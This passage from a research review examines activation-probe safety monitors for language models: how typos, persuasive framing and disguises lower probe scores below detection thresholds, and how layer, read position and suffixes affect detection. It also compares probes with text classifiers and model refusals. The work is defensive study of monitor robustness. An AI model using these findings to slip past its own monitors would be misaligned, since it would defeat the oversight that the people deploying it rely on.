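Replacing the probe means rebuilding part of the monitor, so David and colleagues tested two remedies that keep the linear probe and the single position it reads.

The first was to train it on text with errors. Each training example had one to four randomly chosen kinds of error near the end, including typos, misplaced capitals and wrong punctuation. The test used the same fixed mixture of errors as before.

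The second was to move the read position. The system adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of the suffix, at least 30 tokens away from the typing errors. The model doesn't have to process the message again, because the KV cache stores the key and value vectors that attention computed for earlier tokens. After the probe reads the activation, the system removes the suffix from the cache so that it doesn't affect the model's reply.

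| Probe on one position | Detection, clean text | Detection, errors near the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on errors | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Read after a fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Training on errors recovered about 70% of the loss without reducing detection on clean text, but someone has to guess which errors users will make. The suffix recovered 95% of the loss and doesn't require that guess.

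Distance is only part of the reason. When David and colleagues placed the suffix in a system message, which normally contains the developer's instructions, the remaining rotation was about half as large as when they put the same suffix in the user's message. The fixed wording probably also makes the activations of different messages more alike in ways unrelated to intent, which would explain why detection improved on clean text too.

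The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request on one graphics processor. When the processor handled 32 requests at once, the suffix added 71 to 135 milliseconds, which was about 35% of the original processing time for very short messages and 3% for long ones.

The evidence for the suffix is weaker on new datasets. The suffix raised average detection from 38.9% to 47.2% on clean text, and from about 35% to 43% on misspelt malicious prompts. On familiar data it had also made the probe less sensitive to typos, but on the new datasets typing errors lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. These averages don't show that the suffix makes typos more harmful, because detection can fall further when it starts higher.

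The wording of the suffix also matters. In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared several suffixes on datasets not used to train the probe. The table shows how many percentage points each suffix added to or subtracted from the detection rate without a suffix, at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to read the message carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
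| Asks it to label the message A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Asks it to label the message malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama, the two labelling suffixes raised AUROC by almost the same amount, 3.6 and 3.8 points. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the suffix that named the real categories greatly increased detection, while the one that used A/B labels lowered it. David and Fomin warn that detection at such a low false alarm rate is a noisy measure, although naming the real categories beat the A/B labels on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

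David and Fomin's neutral suffix lowered detection on Llama, whereas the one in the earlier paper raised it by 8.4 points. The two studies used different wording and partly different datasets, so it's unclear which difference is responsible. David and Fomin also rely on the earlier paper's tests with typing errors and didn't repeat them, so they haven't shown that the best suffix for detection also protects against typos.

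### Rounding errors for comparison

Activations also vary when the text is the same. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics processors often change the order when the number of requests they handle at once changes. This numerical non-determinism can change outputs even when the model always chooses the most likely token.

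Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured rounding noise in three models. When Llama-3.1-8B ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing the number of simultaneous requests shifted the activation at the end of the prompt by a median of 1.3% of its length. A 50° turn shifts an activation by 85% of its length, about 65 times as much. A single typo ten tokens before the end turned the final activation by 4.7°, a shift of about 8%, or six times the rounding noise. These ratios are approximate because the two studies used different versions of the model and different texts.

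Rounding changed 0.076% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt. The effect was larger when probes read the model's own output, because a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then continue differently. At the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. Most of the changes in verdict therefore came from the different text, not directly from the rounding.

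In all these tests, detection at 1% false alarms changed by at most 0.34 points, far less than the 12 points lost to typing errors. However, Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, and Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive to rounding because they work on harder data with stricter thresholds. Even so, rounding noise is very unlikely to explain the effect of typing errors.

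### Is failed word assembly the cause?

The rotation measurements don't establish that the probe fails because the model hasn't reassembled the misspelt word, since they used typos that kept the number of tokens the same. If "cat" becomes "car", for example, the model receives one whole-word token in place of another and has nothing to assemble. The activation rotates because the input is a different word. Some of the typos may have affected words of several tokens, where assembly could fail, but the results don't separate these from typos in single-token words.

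The tests of the probe included errors that change how a word splits, but David and colleagues did not measure how much of the lost detection came from changes in splitting. The last-token probe reads the end of the message rather than the misspelt word itself, and by that point attention has combined information from the word with much else.

An activation can also change because the model has detected the error. When "Crance" replaced "France" in a question about the country's capital, the activation at the read position turned by 44.2°. Llama's reply was "I think you meant 'France.' The capital of France is Paris," which shows that the model had identified the intended word and retained information about the misspelling.

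Other evidence suggests that models generally represent such information. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) trained linear probes to tell corrupted tokens from clean ones in four models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were more than 93% accurate in each model's best layer. They may partly have detected unusual fragments rather than misspellings, but either kind of information could change an activation's direction without any loss of the word's meaning.

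The models' replies also suggest that they usually understood the misspelt messages. David and colleagues generated replies to 100 prompts, half of them malicious, using a clean version and a version with each kind of typing error. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the 594 usable pairs of replies. It judged that both replies showed the same understanding of the request in 94.6% of pairs, but were equivalent in only 76.6%.

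| Errors | Same understanding | Equivalent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Near the end | 96–100% | 82–96% |
| In every second word | 84–98% | 50–76% |

The ranges cover the three models and both types of prompt. On malicious prompts, 9.2% of pairs differed in whether the model refused, with 15 changes towards answering and 12 towards refusing. It would therefore be too strong to say that the model behaves the same, especially on heavily misspelt text. Some differences between replies may also have little to do with understanding, since even numerical rounding can change a reply.

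When malicious prompts had errors near the end, Llama's understanding stayed the same in 98% of pairs, while the probe's detection rate fell by 12 points. Although the two tests used different samples, misunderstood requests seem too rare to account for most of the missed detections.

This still doesn't rule out failed assembly of individual words, because a model can often understand a request from context without recovering every word. A more direct test would use Patchscopes to sort misspelt words into those the model can and can't recover, then compare how much each group changes the probe's score. Splitting correctly spelt words in unusual places would also be a useful comparison, because it changes the tokens but not the letters.

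## What probes read at different layers

David and colleagues tested their probes only on the last of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The four-stage account predicts that a middle layer would give a steadier reading of a request's meaning, because the last layers mostly hold the model's upcoming output. The most direct evidence comes from harmful requests, where the upcoming output is often a refusal.

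### The request and the planned reply

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared two positions for reading activations in 15 open chat models. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark who is speaking. The first position is the last token of the request, the earliest point with access to all of it. The second is the last template token before the reply. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last layer at that position, so its decision to answer or refuse has to be readable there.

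They describe the score of a harm monitor as a mixture of two signals:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

*J* is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. *P* represents the model's plan and increases with the probability that the model will refuse, and ε is whatever else affects the score. The mixture of *J* and *P* matters if the monitor is supposed to catch harmful requests that the model wrongly answers. A persuasive framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers *P*, so a score that consists mostly of *P* drops on the requests the monitor is supposed to catch.

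Ordinary detection tests can't separate the two signals, because models refuse most of the obviously harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore used prompts on which two models disagree. Take the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

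$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Here is an invented example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Refused by | Score shared by both models | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the shared score, a prompt that A refused scores higher than one that A answered in three of the four pairs, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. The same pairs count in reverse for B, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25 and Π is zero. Π is zero for any score that ignores which model it comes from. With the models' own scores, A's score ranks all four pairs correctly and B's ranks three correctly, so Π is 0.75.

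A high Π shows that a score follows each model's own decisions. A Π of zero is weaker evidence, since random numbers or a plan shared by all the models would also average zero. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues got a Π of 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply starts with a typical refusal word.

### Where the refusal appears

The monitor studied most closely was Latent Guard, published in 2025. It measures how much closer an activation is to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones, then averages the result over all layers. On about 1,000 prompts, its median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last template token. The reading at the end of the request still contained useful information: it separated harmful from harmless prompts with a median AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.93 at the last template token.

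Mishra and colleagues then examined each layer separately. At the template position, Π was at most 0.01 in layers below 30% of the network's depth and 0.23 to 0.26 in layers above 70%. On a second set of prompts, made by rewording existing requests, the rise began at 40% to 50% of the depth.

This matches the four-stage account, including the change near the midpoint, but only at the template position. At the end of the request, even monitors built to detect the model's own refusals had a Π of about 0.15 on the reworded prompts, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 at the template position. This is probably because the token after the request is part of the template and doesn't depend on the model's reply. Whether a probe reads the model's plan therefore depends on token position as well as depth.

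No layer at either position was both independent of the model's decision and better than the model's refusals at detecting harmful requests. Probes began to outperform the refusals at the same depth where Π began to rise. Probes at late layers seem to detect more because they predict the model's output, which would mean they share its weaknesses.

One harmless prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the template position, matching the model's mistaken refusal. Latent Guard made a more serious error when it missed a harmful request at both positions. The request asked for ways to create fraudulent documents, supposedly for fraud prevention, and Gemma-3-12B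 explained how people fabricate invoices.

If the template position mainly held a judgment of harm, training a probe there on more examples with harm labels should improve it. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe caught 8.2 percentage points more of the harmful reworded prompts than the refusals did, at the same false-alarm rate. With 2,000 examples per class, it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals did, and Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The extra labels apparently moved the probe away from the refusal signal, the more useful signal in this test. However, the researchers chose the probe's layer anew for each training set, so the layer could differ as well as the amount of training data. They also didn't test probes that combine several tokens, which might find a judgment that no single position contains.

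### Choosing a layer for unseen data

Researchers usually choose a probe's layer by trying several and keeping the best. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, tests truthfulness probes on several layers and reports results for the best one in each model. How well the chosen layer works on other data depends on the data used to choose it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Using activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier identified the source dataset with 89% accuracy.

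Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes this shortcut much less useful. The probe trains on all but one of the datasets and then classifies the prompts in the one left out, and this repeats until each dataset has been left out once. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary testing to 0.912 in this test. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points.

Fomin compared five layers of Llama this way, reading the marker that ends the user's message. The table shows accuracy at a fixed threshold. The last column is derived from the results for the separate datasets.

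| Layer | All datasets | BIPIA only | All except BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 71.6% | 7.4% | 82.2% |
| 23 | 71.9% | 7.9% | 82.6% |
| 25 | 74.2% | 14.2% | 84.2% |
| 27 | 82.3% | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| 31 | 81.8% | 63.1% | 85.0% |

Layers 27 and 31 look much better than the others, but most of their lead comes from BIPIA, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Without it, all five layers are within four points of each other. Even the gap on BIPIA may be due more to the threshold than to the layer. About 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so the probe on layer 19 must have scored nearly all of them below the threshold, but it might still have ranked them above harmless prompts.

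The pattern also doesn't hold in a larger model. Layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B is at about the same relative depth as layer 19 of the smaller model, yet probe accuracy on BIPIA was 59.5% at layer 50 and 42.1% at the last layer. On a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the last layer did better, with 64.8% compared with 28.7% at layer 50. Averaged over all datasets, accuracy was almost equal, at 83.0% for layer 50 and 82.5% for the last layer.

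The read position mattered at least as much as the layer. In layer 31 of the smaller model, moving the probe from the end-of-message marker to the last template token raised detection of the direct harmful requests in HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered detection of malicious instructions in emails from 71% to 29%. The distinction between judgment and plan could explain this. A model that is about to refuse a direct request has a plan to refuse that the probe can read, while a model that has been deceived by a hidden instruction does not. As this explanation predicts, results at the template token also improved on two other sets of harmful requests and got slightly worse on the tool-output dataset. However, results on BIPIA hardly changed, and Fomin did not test the explanation.

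For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin picked the layer and position with the highest average accuracy on the held-out datasets. This makes their scores slightly optimistic, because Fomin used the test data to help choose the layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin kept the last layer as a default even though layer 27 did slightly better.

David and colleagues adopted the same default for their tests with typing errors. They report the same result from comparing layers on their own 29 datasets, but give no figures for individual layers. Their probes on the last layer also failed badly on an unfamiliar dataset about using software tools, where all five probe designs flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations.

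Neither sweep tests the prediction about the middle layers. The earliest layer Fomin tried is 60% of the way through the network, past the midpoint where probes for word meaning tend to do best.

### Adding text to change the activations

Text added after the user's message can also change how easily a probe reads intent. David and Fomin found that asking Llama to label the message raised AUROC by almost four points, even when the labels were only A and B. To find out why, they left out one source of attacks and calculated the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. They then tested whether that direction could separate the omitted attacks from harmless prompts.

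In Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC of this test was 0.74 without a suffix and about 0.93 with one. Without a suffix, the directions for different sources of attack were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Using a request for classification as the suffix raised the average to 0.90. The suffix seems to bring different kinds of attack into a common format that a single linear probe can read.

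In Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well without a suffix, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96. David and Fomin suggest that these models therefore had less to gain from one. That fits Qwen, where the suffixes made little difference, but not Llama, where the suffix that names the real categories helped the ordinary last-token probe slightly more than it did in Gemma. Something other than a common direction must explain the improvement in Llama.

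Their results also allow a comparison between two late layers in each model, using four kinds of probe that combine several tokens. Without a suffix, the earlier layer had the higher AUROC in eleven of the twelve comparisons, typically by one or two points. The largest difference was in Gemma, where the maximum probe scored 95.6 in layer 40 and 90.8 in layer 47. When a suffix asked for a label of malicious or benign, the scores were 97.0 and 95.4, so the difference between layers depends partly on the text around the request. These results modestly support the idea that the very last layers are not the best place to read what a request means.

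When a suffix prompts the model for a verdict, the probe might just be reading the verdict the model plans to give. But the labels A and B also worked, and they have no fixed connection with harm, so the planned word is unlikely to be the whole signal. David and Fomin didn't test whether a reading after a suffix is more independent of the model's refusals. Calculating Π at that position would answer this.

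### Combining layers

Instead of choosing a layer, an engineer can give a linear probe the activations of several. The probe learns separate weights for each layer ℓ:

$$s = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b$$

This is more than an average over layers. The residual stream is a running total, so the difference between layers 20 and 10 is what layers 11 to 20 added. If the probe gives layer 20 the weights *v* and layer 10 the weights −*v*, its score includes

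$$v \cdot (h_{20} - h_{10})$$

which measures only that addition. A probe on several layers can therefore use information from the middle of the network even if later layers overwrite it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past a model's safeguards, setting its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

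This is the clearest evidence that combining layers helps, but it doesn't show that a probe's score becomes steadier when the wording changes. Cunningham and colleagues compared different probes on the same attacks. They didn't compare a probe's scores on plain and altered versions of the same request. The probes that read more layers also had more weights to fit.

The extra weights are a disadvantage when labels are scarce. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared the same all-layer design with a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the single-layer probe has 3,584. They trained both on between 32 and one million examples, taken from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, one text says a man served in the US Army and the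 other says he served in the Marine Corps, and only one of them is true.

On these statements, the single-layer probe needed fewer labels to come close to its best performance, but the all-layer probe did better when there were many labels. The all-layer probe needed fewer labels in larger models. To get halfway from chance to its best performance, it needed about 8,200 labels in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 240 in the largest. The comparison between the two probes doesn't isolate the effect of layers, because the all-layer probe also scores every token and uses the highest smoothed score.

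Other studies disagree about how much reading more layers helps. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares probes that read all layers with probes that read a single layer at 80% depth. Linear probes performed about equally well either way. Small neural network probes did better with the single layer on both safety datasets, perhaps because the much larger input from all layers made overfitting easier.

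*ForeSight* (2026) reports a large gain from combining layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The average F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 73.1 for the combined method, 60.9 for the last layer and 59.9 for what the paper calls the best single layer. However, the method also selects which numbers to use from each activation. In Mistral-7B, this selection raised F1 from 80.0 to 86.7, so combining layers probably explains only part of the gain in Llama.

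A simpler design trains a separate probe for each layer, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) does at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, to detect sabotage and deception. Because each probe sees only one layer, it can't learn to subtract one layer's activations from another's.

Combining layers probably protects less against typos than combining tokens does, because a typo rotates the activation at the misspelt word by a similar angle at every depth that David and colleagues measured. If a probe reads all the layers at that position, the typo distorts every input. Combining layers could still help if the errors in different layers push the score in different directions, but none of these studies measured that.

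### Layer and spelling together

No published study seems to vary both the layer and the surface perturbation and measure how a monitor's detection changes. Some studies come close. David and colleagues measured the rotation caused by typos at four depths but tested their probes at only one. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard layer by layer on reworded prompts, but they compared each layer with the model's refusals rather than with that layer's performance on the original wording.

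The third, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), traces the effect of a perturbation through every layer of a model. It uses activation patching to find the layers responsible for the resulting failures, then adds small trained modules to repair them. Adding a module did the most harm at the layers that patching had identified. The study does not cover monitors, but it gives reason to be cautious about choosing a probe's layer by the size of the disturbance there.

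Accuracy on clean text doesn't show which layer is best for detecting misspelled malicious prompts. Suppose a probe on one layer detects 97% of malicious prompts when they are spelled correctly and 85% when they contain typos, while a probe on another layer detects 94% and 92%. Comparing layers on clean text would favor the first, although the second is better for misspelled prompts. The first probe might rely on particular words or fragments that stop being useful when they are misspelled. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't isolate the effect of misspelling either, because a new dataset changes the topic, format and type of attack all at once.

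A small change in score isn't enough by itself, since a probe that gave every prompt the same score would be perfectly stable and useless. A fair comparison would divide the change by the distance between the classes. If *x* is a prompt and *x′* the same prompt with a typo, the measure for layer ℓ could be

$$\text{instability}_\ell = \frac{\text{average of } |s_\ell(x') - s_\ell(x)|}{\text{average malicious score} - \text{average harmless score}}$$

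If typos move the score by 2 in a layer where the classes are 10 apart, the instability is 0.2. If they move it by 1 in a layer where the classes are 2 apart, the instability is 0.5, so the second layer is less stable even though the score changed less.

The experiment would have to calculate instability at several read positions, including the misspelt word and the last template token. At the misspelt word, instability should fall less with depth when the model fails to recover the word than when it succeeds.

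## Activation monitors compared with text classifiers and the model's own answers

A probe that gives both spellings of a request the same score is worth using only if it also catches more or costs less than a detector that ignores activations. Researchers have compared probes with several such detectors, and the results vary by detector.

### Three kinds of rival

A *text classifier* is a separate program that reads the prompt or the reply. The simplest kind counts words, gives rare words more influence (a scheme called TF-IDF), and adds up a learned weight for each word. A sentence-embedding classifier applies learned weights to a vector that a small language model computes from the whole text. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if given suitable instructions in its prompt.

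An *answer-probability score* compares the probabilities that the monitored model assigns to the possible answers to a question, such as whether a statement is correct. For harmful requests, the score can be the probability that the model's reply starts with a typical refusal word.

Using the model's refusals as a monitor takes no extra computation, since a model that declines a request has in effect flagged it. But a refusal is a yes-or-no verdict, so it has no adjustable threshold and only one false-alarm rate. To compare refusals fairly with a probe, researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then count how many harmful prompts each catches.

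Misspellings should affect these alternatives differently. A classifier that counts words ignores a misspelt word it has never seen and still counts the others. One that counts short letter sequences keeps part of the misspelt word, because replacing the "e" in "assembly" changes only three of its six three-letter sequences. Embedding classifiers and guard models have their own tokenizers, so they too must interpret unfamiliar fragments. Refusals and answer probabilities come from the end of the network, so they can benefit when later layers recover a word's meaning, which a probe in a middle layer would miss.

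*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) shows that text classifiers can differ greatly in how well they handle altered text, though the task was to sort 195 texts into twelve topics, not to detect harm. On clean text, a fine-tuned neural network scored 92.8% and a TF-IDF classifier 88.2%. After edits to 15% of the characters, the network fell to 77.4%, while the TF-IDF classifier still scored 87.7%. Writing everything in capitals lowered the network's accuracy by 16 points and did not change the TF-IDF classifier's. Many words in a text usually indicate its topic, so a classifier can still identify the topic when some of them are altered. Whether a request is harmful may depend on a single word, and if that word were altered, the TF-IDF classifier would have much less evidence left to use.

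### True and false statements under typos and translation

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* compares probes with an answer-probability score in ten models. The main test uses simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The researchers altered these statements with one to five typos, stray punctuation, inverted Yoda-style word order, translation into French or Spanish, and negation, which also reverses the correct label.

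A linear probe and a small neural network each read the last token of the statement. The answer-based score, called P(True), uses a prompt that contains six solved examples and then asks whether a new statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

To put such different alterations on one scale, the researchers used perplexity, the measure of prediction error:

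$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Bigr)$$

Here $u_i$ is the *i*-th of *N* tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Each altered version of the dataset has an average perplexity and an AUROC, and the researchers fitted a straight line through these points. Its slope is zero if a detector works equally well however unusual the text is, and a steeper negative slope means AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. The table gives the slopes for five of the models.

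| Model | Linear probe | Neural network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, and P(True) then fell faster than either probe. (The paper's main text swaps the two probes' slopes, so this report follows its detailed tables.) The difference between P(True) and the probes is less than two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. It was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where P(True) had a slope of −1.25 and the probes had slopes of −0.42 and −0.46. On two other datasets, the three methods declined at similar rates.

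The order reverses in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where both probes were less robust than P(True) on all four datasets. The neural network probe's slope on the true-false statements was steeper in this model than in any other. This is some evidence against the idea that better word assembly in larger models will make their activations steadier.

Part of the effect of model size may come from measuring the slopes against perplexity, which depends on the model as well as the text and is usually lower for larger models. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 in two models, while perplexity rises by 100 in the small one and by only 50 in the large one. The slope is −0.002 per unit of perplexity in the small model and −0.004 in the large one, although both lost the same amount of AUROC. The paper's slopes also can't be read as points of AUROC. The paper calls them standardized, but one of them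 is −5.3, and no slope could be steeper than −1 if both variables had the same spread. Differences in perplexity between models don't explain why P(True) overtook the probes, since all three methods share the same perplexities within a model.

The choice of layers might explain this. The researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. These span the second half of the 8B model's 32 layers. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they leave out everything between about 35% and 90% of the depth, where a probe might have been steadier.

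The probes also had help that a working monitor wouldn't normally get. For every alteration, the researchers trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. This is the right way to test whether the activations still separate true from false at all, but a monitor trained once on clean text would probably do worse. P(True) had no retraining, so the comparison favours the probes, and their narrow lead in the 8B model is weak evidence that a deployed probe would withstand the alterations better than the model's own answers.

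Retraining probably also explains why negation left both probes' AUROC unchanged but noticeably lowered P(True)'s. A retrained probe can learn whatever pattern negated statements produce, while P(True) depends on the model handling the "not" correctly. Typos and changes to punctuation or word order reduced AUROC roughly in line with how much they raised perplexity. Translation reduced AUROC more while hardly raising perplexity, so a text with low perplexity can still be hard for a probe to classify.

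### Harmful requests in other words

Mishra and colleagues ran the most careful comparison for harmful requests. Their test set has 2,248 reworded prompts, of which 1,712 are harmful. Of the harmful prompts, 662 change the surface wording through slang, dialect, technical terms, question form or misspellings. Another 750 add a persuasive justification, and 300 use disguises meant to get past a model's safeguards. The harmless prompts are 300 ordinary requests in the same disguises and 236 requests with alarming words, such as one asking for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay.

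The researchers tested 38 detectors on 15 models. Each detector combined a detection method, a training set and one of two read positions. The text classifiers learned from the same examples as the probes, so any difference in their results comes from reading text instead of activations. This doesn't apply to Llama Guard 3, which the researchers used as Meta released it. The table shows results for the read position at the end of the request, with 2,000 training examples per class. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts a detector flags when it raises as many false alarms as the model's refusals do.

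| Detector | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Probability of a refusal word | | 31.4% |
| Model's refusal | | 32.1% |

The probes clearly beat word counts but not sentence embeddings, even though the embedding model is far smaller than most of the language models the probes read. With 500 examples per class, the probes had an AUROC of at most 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the linear embedding classifier. On prompts similar to the training data, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 and TF-IDF reached 0.96 to 0.98, so a test without reworded prompts would have shown almost none of these differences.

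Each figure in the table is a median over 15 models, and subtracting one median from another can mislead. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model | Refusal catches | Monitor catches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| B | 32% | 44% | 12 points |
| C | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| **Median** | 32% | 44% | 5 points |

The medians are 12 points apart, but the monitor's typical advantage is 5 points. In the real data, the neural network probe's median was 3.9 points above the refusal's, but the median difference was 2.2 points. The linear probe's median was 0.6 points below the refusal's, but the median difference was 2.0 points in the refusal's favour. Neither probe was consistently better or worse than the refusal, and each comparison was clear-cut in only a few models. The linear probe's AUROC was higher than the linear embedding classifier's by a median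 of 0.015, with a clear advantage for the probe in three models and for the embeddings in one.

### Surface changes and persuasion

The pooled results combine two different cases. When harmful requests were reworded on the surface, the models refused 64.8% of them, and most activation readers at the end of the request caught fewer, between 30% and 62%. When the requests were framed persuasively, the models refused only 4.7%, and most activation readers caught more, up to 26% for those at the end of the request.

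Activations also beat sentence embeddings on persuasion prompts. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, with a clear gain in all 15 models. A likely reason is that a large model represents what someone is asking for separately from the reasons they give, while a small embedding model mixes the two in one vector. The study didn't test this explanation.

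Surface rewording is the closer comparison for misspelt words, and the model's own behaviour was the better detector in that case. This fits the evidence that models usually understand a misspelt request even when a probe's score changes. The result isn't conclusive for misspellings, because Mishra and colleagues report no separate figures for them, and the results may differ from those for slang or dialect.

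With enough training data, surface rewording only slightly worsened the ranking of prompts. For Latent Guard, which compares activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, rewording lowered AUROC by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and by 0.02 with 2,000. The loss from persuasion remained with more training data.

Llama Guard's ranking was even steadier, and no kind of rewording lowered its AUROC by more than 0.03. But when a persuasive justification was added to the requests it had flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% of them. The justification lowered the scores of harmful prompts without changing their order much, so they fell below a fixed threshold. Typing errors can push prompts below a probe's threshold in the same way.

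The linear probe appears to catch harmful requests that the models miss only when the two are compared without matching their false-alarm rates on reworded prompts. When the researchers set the probe's threshold on clean harmless prompts, it flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. The models refused 4.5% of those harmless prompts.

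The comparison also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When it was set only on harmless prompts containing alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusal did, because the probe had been trained not to react to such words. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the disguised harmless prompts.

### Why a reading just before the reply catches more

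Latent Guard did detect harmful prompts better than the model's own refusals when it read the last template token before the reply. It caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts, with a median gain of 7.4 points. This is surprising because, as the comparison of judgment and plan suggests, a reading at that token mostly follows the model's own decision.

A monitor can gain on the refusal only by catching requests that the model answered, and it loses whenever it misses one that the model refused. If the model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, and the monitor catches a share $h_{\text{ref}}$ of the refused ones and $h_{\text{ans}}$ of the answered ones, the gain is

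$$\Delta = (1-r)\,h_{\text{ans}} - r\,(1-h_{\text{ref}})$$

With the median values, the monitor catches 18% of the answered requests and misses 6% of the refused ones:

$$0.68 \times 0.18 - 0.32 \times 0.06 \approx 0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10$$

This is higher than 7.4 points because it again combines medians from different models.

Many of those "answered" requests were not really answered. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which misses refusals worded differently. A language model checked 135 replies that this rule had counted as answers and judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals. Part of the monitor's apparent gain over the model therefore comes from the phrase list's errors. A more accurate count of refusals would also make the probes at the end of the request look worse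 by comparison.

A much stronger text classifier beat both the model and the probes. Jev, a commercial service from the company TypeSafe, receives the prompt with a written definition of harm and returns the probability that the prompt is harmful. Its AUROC was 0.90, and it caught 66.8% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals. TypeSafe hasn't published the model's size or training data, and each score requires a call to an outside service. Persuasive framing also reversed Jev's verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form.

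### What a probe learns from its examples

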